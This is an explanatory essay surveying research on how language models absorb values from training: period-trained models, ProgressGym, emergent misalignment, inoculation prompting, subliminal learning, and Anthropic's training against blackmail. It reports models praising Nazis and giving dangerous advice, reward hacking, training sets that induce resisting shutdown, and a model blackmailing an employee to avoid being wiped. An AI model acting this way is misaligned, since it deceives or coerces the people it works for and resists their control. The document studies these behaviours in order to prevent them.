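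The Polish models can reproduce the prejudices of their period. But a prejudice counts as a value only if it guides choices, such as which of two applicants gets a post, and continuing a newspaper column involves no such choice. Questions about new situations may not reveal the models' values either. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model gave the year as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. A model that treats a new situation as an old one cannot show how people of the period would have judged the new one.

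### Anachronism

Asking a modern model to play a person from the past is cheaper than training one from scratch, but it risks anachronism, in which present-day knowledge, assumptions, style or norms appear in a period where they do not belong. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested two alternatives to training from scratch, using books from 1905 to 1914. They first asked GPT-4o to continue passages from the books in the same style. A program trained to date prose most often placed the continuations in the 21st century, even when GPT-4o had seen 20 examples. They then fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages, and the program could barely distinguish the dates of its prose from those of genuine passages.

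Expert readers were harder to fool. For this test, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on passages about subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beri-beri, which many writers then blamed on a fungus. Readers had to pick the real passage out of four, three of which were written by models. They chose the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30%, where guessing would give 25% each. The researchers tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation may need a model trained on period prose from the start. However, fine-tuning can change more than style. Training a modern model on archaic bird names alone has led it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

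Attitudes were especially hard to judge. When other experts rated passages one at a time, they had to decide "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" The divergence test requires a known right answer, but even specialists in the period had to look things up and still often disagreed.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by taking the right answers from old texts. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 sources from 1831 to 1930, and each question specifies a context. For example, one asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu wrote in his book that Indians took the first steps. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so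 a model could reproduce an outlook of the period perfectly and still be wrong about Basu's.

The benchmark scores models in two ways. The first method compares the probability a model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model scored highest on this measure. On questions that call for a passage suited to a particular context, it ranked a real answer first 25% of the time, compared with 14% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. In the second method, models write their own answers, and other AI models judge them against real passages and wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on these questions and talkie's chatbot scored 32.9, on a scale where real passages average 90.

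GPT-5.6 could score higher without sharing more of the period's outlook. It has had access to far more text, including modern histories, and can work out what a Victorian might have written, just as a system can describe the nurse's priorities without following them. Underwood and colleagues also found that the strongest modern models tend to caricature the past. In the models' fiction, characters use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become exaggeratedly pious. The probability test comes closer to measuring what talkie absorbed from its texts, but it mixes attitudes with facts and wording, and talkie's base model was right less than half the time in every category.

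### Whose outlook survives in print

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these models represent surviving archives, which depend on who could write, what kinds of writing they produced and what later generations kept. Even a perfect model of old texts would not be a model of the people who lived then, so Poibeau distinguishes between claims about texts, claims about how people discussed a subject and claims about what a population believed.

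The bias is easy to see in the models. When Breen asked talkie 70 times about its age, profession and home, it overwhelmingly answered as a man, often living in London, with an occupation such as physician or journalist. Almost 98% of the 1913 model's training text comes from books in Harvard's library. Underwood and colleagues deliberately added books by women and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man to their benchmark, but accept that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the makers of another family of period models warn that such models may reproduce the colonial hierarchies of their archives. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) objects that presenting talkie as "an LM from 1930" treats one version of history as someone from the past.

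Published writing is also an uneven guide to how people of its time behaved. A conduct book that tells young men not to swear suggests that many of them did. People may have written few arguments about a practice that nearly everyone accepted, because nobody needed to defend it. Ledgers and court files can partly correct for this because they record what people chose, but they usually cover a narrow range of decisions.

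### Learning how values change

A model trained on a past era's writings preserves, at best, that era's outlook, including the parts people later regretted. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would likewise entrench moral blind spots that nobody has noticed yet. They asked whether an AI could learn from history how values change.

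Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and divided it by century, from the 13th to the 21st. To represent the people of each century, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, for a total of 18 models. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 questions and answers that took no moral position and could have come from any century.

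To compare the models' values, Qiu and colleagues took 1,868 questions from existing studies and questionnaires on morality and worldviews. They expanded these to about 5,000 by rewording them and having a language model write similar ones. One of the original questions asks whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the loss or tell the professor that there was a family tragedy. Each model gets 19 scores based on its answers, covering rules such as not deceiving people, concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and general views of the world. Two models are compared by the cosine similarity of their scores, which is 1 when the scores are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

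A learner, which is another language model, then goes through the centuries in order. At each step, it receives the current century's preferences between pairs of answers. There are three tasks:

- In the following task, the learner's score depends on how similar it is to the model of the current century.
- In the predicting task, the learner gets the same information, but similarity to later centuries counts for more.
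- In the co-evolving task, the learner's answers also become training data for the model that represents people, so each influences the other. The score depends on how close the human stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method retrains the learner on each century's preferences as they arrive. Another extends past trends to forecast the next century's preferences. Suppose the 18th-century model ranked answer B above answer A, recorded as −1, and the 19th-century model ranked A above B, recorded as +1. A straight line through these points gives +3 for the 20th century, so the learner trains on three copies of "A is better". If both models had ranked A higher, the forecast would stay at +1. A third method fits a curve through the scores from three centuries instead of a line through two.

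The table shows each method's best score when the learner trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model from comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

| Method | Following (maximum 8) | Predicting (maximum 45) | Co-evolving (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences only | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight line | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curve | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

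Forecasting did not help the learner predict, and only the curve helped it co-evolve. With RLHF, the curve did best at both following and predicting, but repeated training sometimes left a learner unable to answer questions. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

The scores also look better than they are. A score of 7.03 out of 8 means an average similarity of 0.88, but two models can have a higher similarity than that and still rank values in opposite order. For example, if one model scores 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on loyalty, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6, their similarity is 0.92.

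It is also doubtful whether the 18 models represent people of the past. Llama 3 had learned from a great deal of modern text before it was trained on any from the 13th century, and another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. Asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model replied that "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A modern textbook might describe the belief this way, but someone who held it is unlikely to have done so. On some moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but a shared starting model would also produce similar answers. They acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends.

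Later work supports this criticism. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on period texts keep historical periods more distinct than a fine-tuned modern model does. A new version of ProgressGym could use such models, but it would need one for each century, and there is little text from the earliest centuries.

The scoring treats closeness to later centuries as progress, and better models would not fix that. An AI that anticipated a moral decline would score as well as one that anticipated an improvement, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress. The last standard is the 21st-century model, so the tasks cannot reveal the present-day blind spots that prompted the project. Judgements can also change when values do not. People stopped executing witches partly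 because they stopped believing in witches, but a learner given only the change in verdicts might infer that people had become more merciful.

### An era's judgements or its capacity to revise them

The choice between a period model and something like ProgressGym depends on what should be passed on. One position is that a model should inherit the era's judgements, that is, what its people approved of and condemned. Researchers can at least partly check these against the record, and a system that departs from them is transmitting someone else's values. But a model that faithfully learned the judgements of American slaveholders in 1850 would defend slavery, and would keep defending it.

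The other position is that a learner should receive the abilities that led people to revise such judgements, including the ability to learn facts, notice inconsistencies and listen to those they had harmed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early statement of this position, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. An AI built this way in 1850 could have given up the moral views of its time.

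This kind of extrapolation is very different from extending past trends in preferences, which can only raise or lower support for answers already on the questionnaire. A person who hears a new argument may reach a conclusion that nobody held before. Qiu and colleagues recognise this gap, saying that new concepts seem to have been a primary force in moral progress, and suggest using AI to reason about moral philosophy as another approach.

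Old texts may contain some of what the second position requires, since abolitionists' arguments survive alongside those of slaveholders. But no record shows what people would have wanted under Yudkowsky's conditions, because nobody has ever met those conditions. Someone would have to decide which changes of mind count as learning and which as manipulation. That decision requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour.

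Models trained on the writings of a past era would allow a partial test. Researchers could train a model on texts up to 1830, show it the testimony and arguments that abolitionists published afterwards, and see whether its verdicts on slavery changed. They would also have to show it bad arguments that were equally eloquent. If those changed its verdicts just as easily, the model would have learned to go along with whatever it last read.

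## What language models pick up from examples

The period models got their outlook from billions of words. Fine-tuning can change an existing model's outlook with a few thousand examples or fewer, even if none of them mentions a value. How the outlook changes depends partly on what the model has already learned.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account of how this works. To predict text well, a model must learn to imitate the many people and characters who appear in it. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies users see. To predict what an example will teach, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example does not show.

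Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and 1% that it is malicious, and that a careful programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of programs while a malicious one does so in 50%. One program with a hole multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 25, which raises the probability to about 20%. Three such programs raise it above 99%. But if the user had asked for a flawed program to use in a lesson, both characters would have supplied one, and the probability would stay at 1%. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the persona account predicts the same pattern.

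The account also leads to less obvious predictions. If a company keeps its chatbot's instructions secret by training it to answer "I don't know" when users ask about them, the chatbot should become more willing to lie elsewhere, because the answer is untrue. Training it to say that it can't discuss them should not have this effect. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the clinic's phone log might learn to imitate a nurse who holds slots back on Fridays out of prudence, or one who does so because they have stopped caring. In the second case, the indifference might spread to other days and tasks.

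### Insecure code

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave worse in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their experiment. The original team fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on programming requests, each paired with an answer containing insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When asked about other topics, such as how to make a quick buck, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and 50% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

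Two control experiments help explain it. In one, the answers to the same requests contained secure code. In the other, the answers were insecure, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour on the standard questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the original result as an erosion of the model's safety training. If insecure code alone caused that erosion, however, the second control should have shown a similar effect. The persona account explains the difference, since a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

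Other teams have found the same effect with different examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports among the training sets that produce it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

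One replication doesn't fit the persona account well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The training also produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects ill intent in the odd answers. That may be so, but liking bad music is weak evidence of malice, and if malice can be read into any example after the fact, the account doesn't predict much.

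In practice, a company's training data would contain good examples as well as bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the researchers told it to answer in a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under the same instruction was still 22.3%.

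A similar pattern appeared with recipes. In one training set, a fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. As with the divergence test, a good score is reassuring only if the tests include cases that would trigger the bad behaviour.

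### The same examples under a different instruction

The control with the willing user suggests a remedy, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. Engineers train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model then answered unrelated questions in the same way. They repeated the training with the same answers but added an instruction to every example. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

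For the insecure code, they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. When the instruction was removed afterward, the model still wrote insecure code but misbehaved much less on other subjects. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them failed, so the meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches the child to bully.

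This matters to companies because models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), which can also lead to emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a report that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90% in training a commercial model.

However, the unwanted trait may still be there. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models misbehaved again when given harmless instructions, such as one to seek the truth. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that users had asked for, it also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time to questions that imitated those requests, although the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

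In one test, the researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A model trained on this mix called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual format as the 90. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a technique called inoculation. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. When tested with it, the nine in which inoculation had worked called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

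Inoculation worked somewhat better for GPT-4.1 when the model wrote its own training answers. Under the inoculation instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on its own false answers to trivia questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Qwen3-32B did not reliably benefit from training on its own answers.

The clinic could try inoculation by labeling every Friday refusal "written by a tired nurse" and dropping the label once the system is in use. But the team would first have to decide that the refusals were mistakes, because inoculation can only apply a normative assumption that someone has already made.

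### Old bird names

In late 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the result mentioned in the previous section, in which training a model on outdated bird names made it answer as if it were the 19th century. Marks and colleagues give an example in which the model said the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The persona account easily explains this, because the people who used those names mostly lived at that time. Erosion of safety training does not explain it, since old bird names are not unsafe.

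The number of states is a fact, not a value, so this answer alone does not show that the model also adopted the period's attitudes. But it does show that examples can imply an author nobody described, and a 19th-century author would have had values too.

People find it hard to predict such effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a program that searches for harmless-looking training sets with hidden effects. One of its methods generates examples from descriptions of possible training sets, fine-tunes a small model on the examples from each description, and measures what changes. It then keeps and varies the descriptions that worked best. Together, the methods found 6,575 training sets, of about 150 examples each, that produced one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm.

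Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these sets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%; guessing would give 50%. Because the program searched for surprising cases, these figures don't measure how common such effects are in ordinary training. Ye and colleagues do cite a case from ordinary training, in which Anthropic found, only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that examples meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

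Once training has begun, it may be easier to predict how often a persona will appear outside the training subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models and found that a persona's frequency within the training subject often had a regular relationship with its frequency elsewhere. Unsafe behaviour also spread more when training changed only the network's earlier layers.

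### Preferences passed on in numbers

A language model can pick up a preference that no reader could have predicted from the training examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and it happened mainly when the teacher and student had started as copies of the same model.

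In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two open models and proposed an explanation. They trained each student model on 10,000 examples and tested its preferences with 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Blank and colleagues found that telling a model to love cats shifts its activations by roughly the same amount whatever the text. They call this shift a steering vector and calculate it as

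average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral instruction

The shift in the model's activations makes it more likely to name cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, so it also comes to prefer cats.

Several tests support this. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they gave the teacher the vector without an instruction, the preference still reached the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed over half of its new preference.

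The explanation also accounts for two kinds of failure. The first occurs between different models, because the same preference affects their choice of numbers differently. OLMo's vectors, for example, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written. The second occurred with four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), whose vectors could not make the model express a preference for them. Preferences for these animals did not pass to the student either.

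In these experiments, the effect also depended on low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. It did not appear when training changed the whole network. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples. The method can also pass on skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, which the teacher had been specially trained to do.

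The persona account does little to explain this, because no sort of person writes number sequences that reveal a love of owls. The examples pass on the preference only to a model with nearly the same network as the one that wrote them. The nurse's own ledger could not pass on a preference this way. But if an AI model had written the entries and the team fine-tuned a copy of that model on them, the copy might pick up the model's preferences even if the team had first deleted every line that mentioned them.

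### Training on one value and measuring the others

Most of these experiments were designed to show a surprising result. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary values more systematically. It used 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, preferring reversible actions, and avoiding padding.

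The researchers used two methods to fine-tune four base models, two Olmo and two Qwen, on one value at a time. The first was direct preference optimisation with 4,000 pairs of answers per value, with one answer in each pair clearly closer to the value. They had enough existing data to do this for 49 of the values. The second method was to fine-tune on answers that followed the value, written in response to 5,000 artificial prompts.

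They then tested every model on 11,188 scenarios, each with two possible actions favoured by different values. Another language model judged how well each choice fitted the value being measured. Let a be a base model's average score on some value, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on a different value. The generalisation score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least as large as a

(a′ − a) / a if a′ is smaller

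Suppose a base model scores 0.6 on honest feedback. If training on reversible actions raises this to 0.8, the generalisation score is 0.5, because the model has closed half the gap to a perfect score. If the training lowers it to 0.3, the generalisation score is −0.5, because the model's score has halved. A generalisation score of −1 means the trained model never acts on the value. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios, where it is set against around 60 other values, so a fall usually reflects more than a direct conflict with the value used in training.

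Liu and colleagues next asked whether they could predict these scores before training. They represented each value as a list of numbers and measured how similar each pair of lists was. They then compared the similarities with the generalisation scores using Spearman's correlation, ρ, which is 1 if more similar pairs always have higher scores and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

Lists based on the meaning of the values' written descriptions had a ρ of only 0.05, while the best lists based on the models' activations reached 0.45. For one such list, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations for answers that opposed a value from its average activations for answers that supported it. The highest possible ρ was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

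A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so most of the side effects remain hard to predict. But the comparison suggests that a developer cannot rely on a value's name or definition to predict them. Two values that sound unrelated may still change together because the model behaves similarly when it follows them.

The activation lists also helped in choosing combinations of values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 more models on six values each, then inserted into each conversation an answer that violated those values. Models whose six values had more similar activations were more likely to return to those values afterwards (ρ = 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions did not significantly predict this.

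Teaching a model good values can also have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic led them to make more errors and tell users what they wanted to hear. Examples of kindness may therefore also teach a model to flatter.

### Values, roles or styles

A sceptic could say that the examples taught these models a writing style or a role to play, rather than values. Only tests in which the models' choices change, not just their wording, can answer that objection.

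A change of style can explain the Spanish answers and the capitals, but dangerous medical advice differs from safe advice in more than style. The fall in the honesty score after training on risky financial data is also hard to explain by style. Liu and colleagues' scenarios provide better evidence because they require a choice between two actions. Even so, some of their 66 values, such as avoiding padding, are close to styles, and the judge may have responded partly to tone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that models trained on a narrow subject show traces of it even when they process random text, so some apparent changes of character may be the training subject appearing in other answers.

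The idea that the models are playing a role has more support. A model that is harmless on a road trip and harmful on a fishing trip seems to have learned a role associated with the sea. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested how far behaviour learned in one role spreads. When a model learned reward hacking while playing a role called Competitor, the behaviour scored 34.6 points on a measure of how far it stayed within that role. The score fell to 2.0 when the researchers first trained the model to respond in that role as it would by default, so behaviour learned in a role close to the model's usual one spread almost everywhere.

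That result blurs the distinction between a role and a value. If training gives a model a role that it plays in every conversation, the training has transmitted that role's values, but if the model plays the role only when someone mentions fish, the training has transmitted those values only for conversations that mention fish, if at all.

Measurements inside the models show that the changes are more general than the examples. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature that is more active in emergently misaligned models. Researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this feature. It is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on a type of character the model had already learned.

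In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in 14 models. They found separate directions in the activations for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and these matched how people had labelled the moral content of Reddit posts. Adding one of the directions to a model's activations shifted its moral judgements predictably. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models do more than mimic moral language. But finding a concept of loyalty in a model does not show that the Assistant is loyal, since a novelist also needs that concept to write a convincing traitor.

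Some explanations of the spreading don't involve personas. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work arguing that training finds a general tendency to misbehave more easily than one confined to a single subject. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proposes a geometric explanation of why small changes to a network affect unrelated behaviour. These could be true alongside the persona account. The game agents that preferred crosses to red objects were also following a tendency of the network, in a choice that their training had left open.

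A single misalignment score can hide differences between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that divides emergent misalignment into parts, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest why such a benchmark is needed. With the template that looked like code, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code in training. But on some questions, including one in which the user offered to grant the model a wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. If the examples had simply made one malicious character stronger, the rate should have risen on every question.

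## Training on reasons as well as examples

The clinic could add a column to its ledger for the nurse's reasons. Suppose the nurse had written "infection may spread by tonight" beside one entry and "can't breathe lying down" beside another. The 200 choices would be the same, but a reader would conclude that the nurse cared about sickness and not about age. A language model fine-tuned on the annotated ledger might learn the same thing.

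The persona account gives some reason to expect this. Many different characters would refuse to blackmail someone, including one who only fears getting caught. Fewer would refuse and explain that nobody should use another person's private life against them. A rationale can therefore narrow down the character behind an example, although, as with court judgments, the written reason may not be the real one.

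### Refusals with more and less explanation

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained later versions of Claude not to do such things.

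The researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then had Claude write tens of thousands of similar situations, each with a goal for the model and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not choose the unethical option. Although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the tests, the rate fell only to 15%.

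They then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to admit uncertainty about the right course of action. They deleted these instructions from the transcripts before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their result supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The plainer transcripts contained some reasons too. In one, an assistant that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The most effective instructions also told the model to object openly to rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. The better transcripts may therefore have taught Sonnet 4 what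 else it could do in a dilemma, as well as why it should refuse.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Another drawback of a training set that resembles the test is that it may fix only the behaviour the test measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like these and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

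Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote a set of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to recommend a threshold and says the decision belongs to the engineer's colleagues and perhaps regulators. It asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

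| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times the size, even though the model had no tools in these conversations and faced no temptation of its own. It also produced the best results on a broader test of misaligned behaviour.

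To produce each conversation, Claude drafted a user's question from a section of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then revised the question. It answered under instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Skipping the revision of the question made little difference.

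These conversations are also demonstrations, since each shows Claude answering a question. The study therefore compares bare examples with carefully reasoned ones, not examples with principles. The cause of the drop from 19% to 1% is also uncertain, because Claude could change the advice as well as the explanation when rewriting an answer, and a first draft would normally have contained some explanation already. The drop shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but not how much of that quality comes from the reasons.

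In sample responses from the Kyle test, a typical model that chose blackmail wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because its goal was to serve American interests and it could not do so once wiped. After training on the advice, Sonnet 4 considered five options and rejected blackmail as "a fundamental betrayal of basic ethical principles". It accepted the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it. The first response already mentioned the moral problem, so the training seems to have changed how much the problem affected the decision.

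### Documents and stories about a character

Engineers can also explain a character's values to a model without example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss Claude's constitution. They added stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its thinking. They trained a base model to predict the next piece of text in this material, as in ordinary pretraining, and then gave it general training in conversation.

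On the blackmail test, the rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. These figures are not comparable with the 22% above, which averages three kinds of dilemma for a finished model. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know what made the stories work. They had written many of them to show good mental health, such as an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation, but any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

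They suspect that when a model meets a situation its safety training did not cover, it falls back on what it learned about AIs from science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the persona account, since a different name may lead the model to act as a different character.

A model could memorise a description of good character without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled more facts about the constitution also blackmailed less, and inferred that the models had absorbed its content to some extent. This is fairly weak evidence, because the models trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could improve recall and behaviour independently.

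They also found that the models gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which suggests that the models had not fully adopted the character. This gap remained after training on answers that followed the constitution and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without reporting those values as its own.

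Kutasov and colleagues list several limitations. They do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. Their tests cover a finite set of failures, so a score of zero does not guarantee safety. Most experiments used small and medium-sized models, and other companies may get different results. They also cannot fully explain why documents work better than conversations for teaching the constitution.

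OpenAI got a different result. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, taken from a data set made for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The documents explained why each AI avoided the alternative. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but on realistic tests with tools it did no better than a model that wasn't trained on them. On most conversation tests, documents about badly behaved AIs helped about as much as documents about well-behaved ones.

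Differences between the two studies may explain this. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would later play, whereas OpenAI's described various fictional AIs. OpenAI also left out all safety training to see the effect of the documents alone. OpenAI's result shows at least that training on many stories with reasons is not enough by itself.

### A sentence about boxes

Anthropic's experiments changed many things at once. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the same idea on a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 150 maths problems with worked solutions ending in a boxed answer. These examples fitted both "box every answer" and "box answers to maths problems". The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as gifts,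 food and technical problems.

With the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to the new questions. When every training solution began with "I always put my final answer in" followed by the typesetting command for a box, it boxed 94.5%. The rate was 97.4% when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training loss, so the model learned to box its answers without being trained to produce the boxes themselves. This is partly because language models tend to continue in line with what they have just written. Even without any training, putting the sentence at the start of a model's reply makes it more likely to use a box.

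The sentence is a reason only in a loose sense, because it describes what the model always does without explaining why. De la Fuente and Conmy call it a deliberately weak version of the reasoning in Anthropic's study. The nurse's equivalent would be "I always see the sicker patient first", which would rule out "favour the older" without explaining why it is good to treat the sick.

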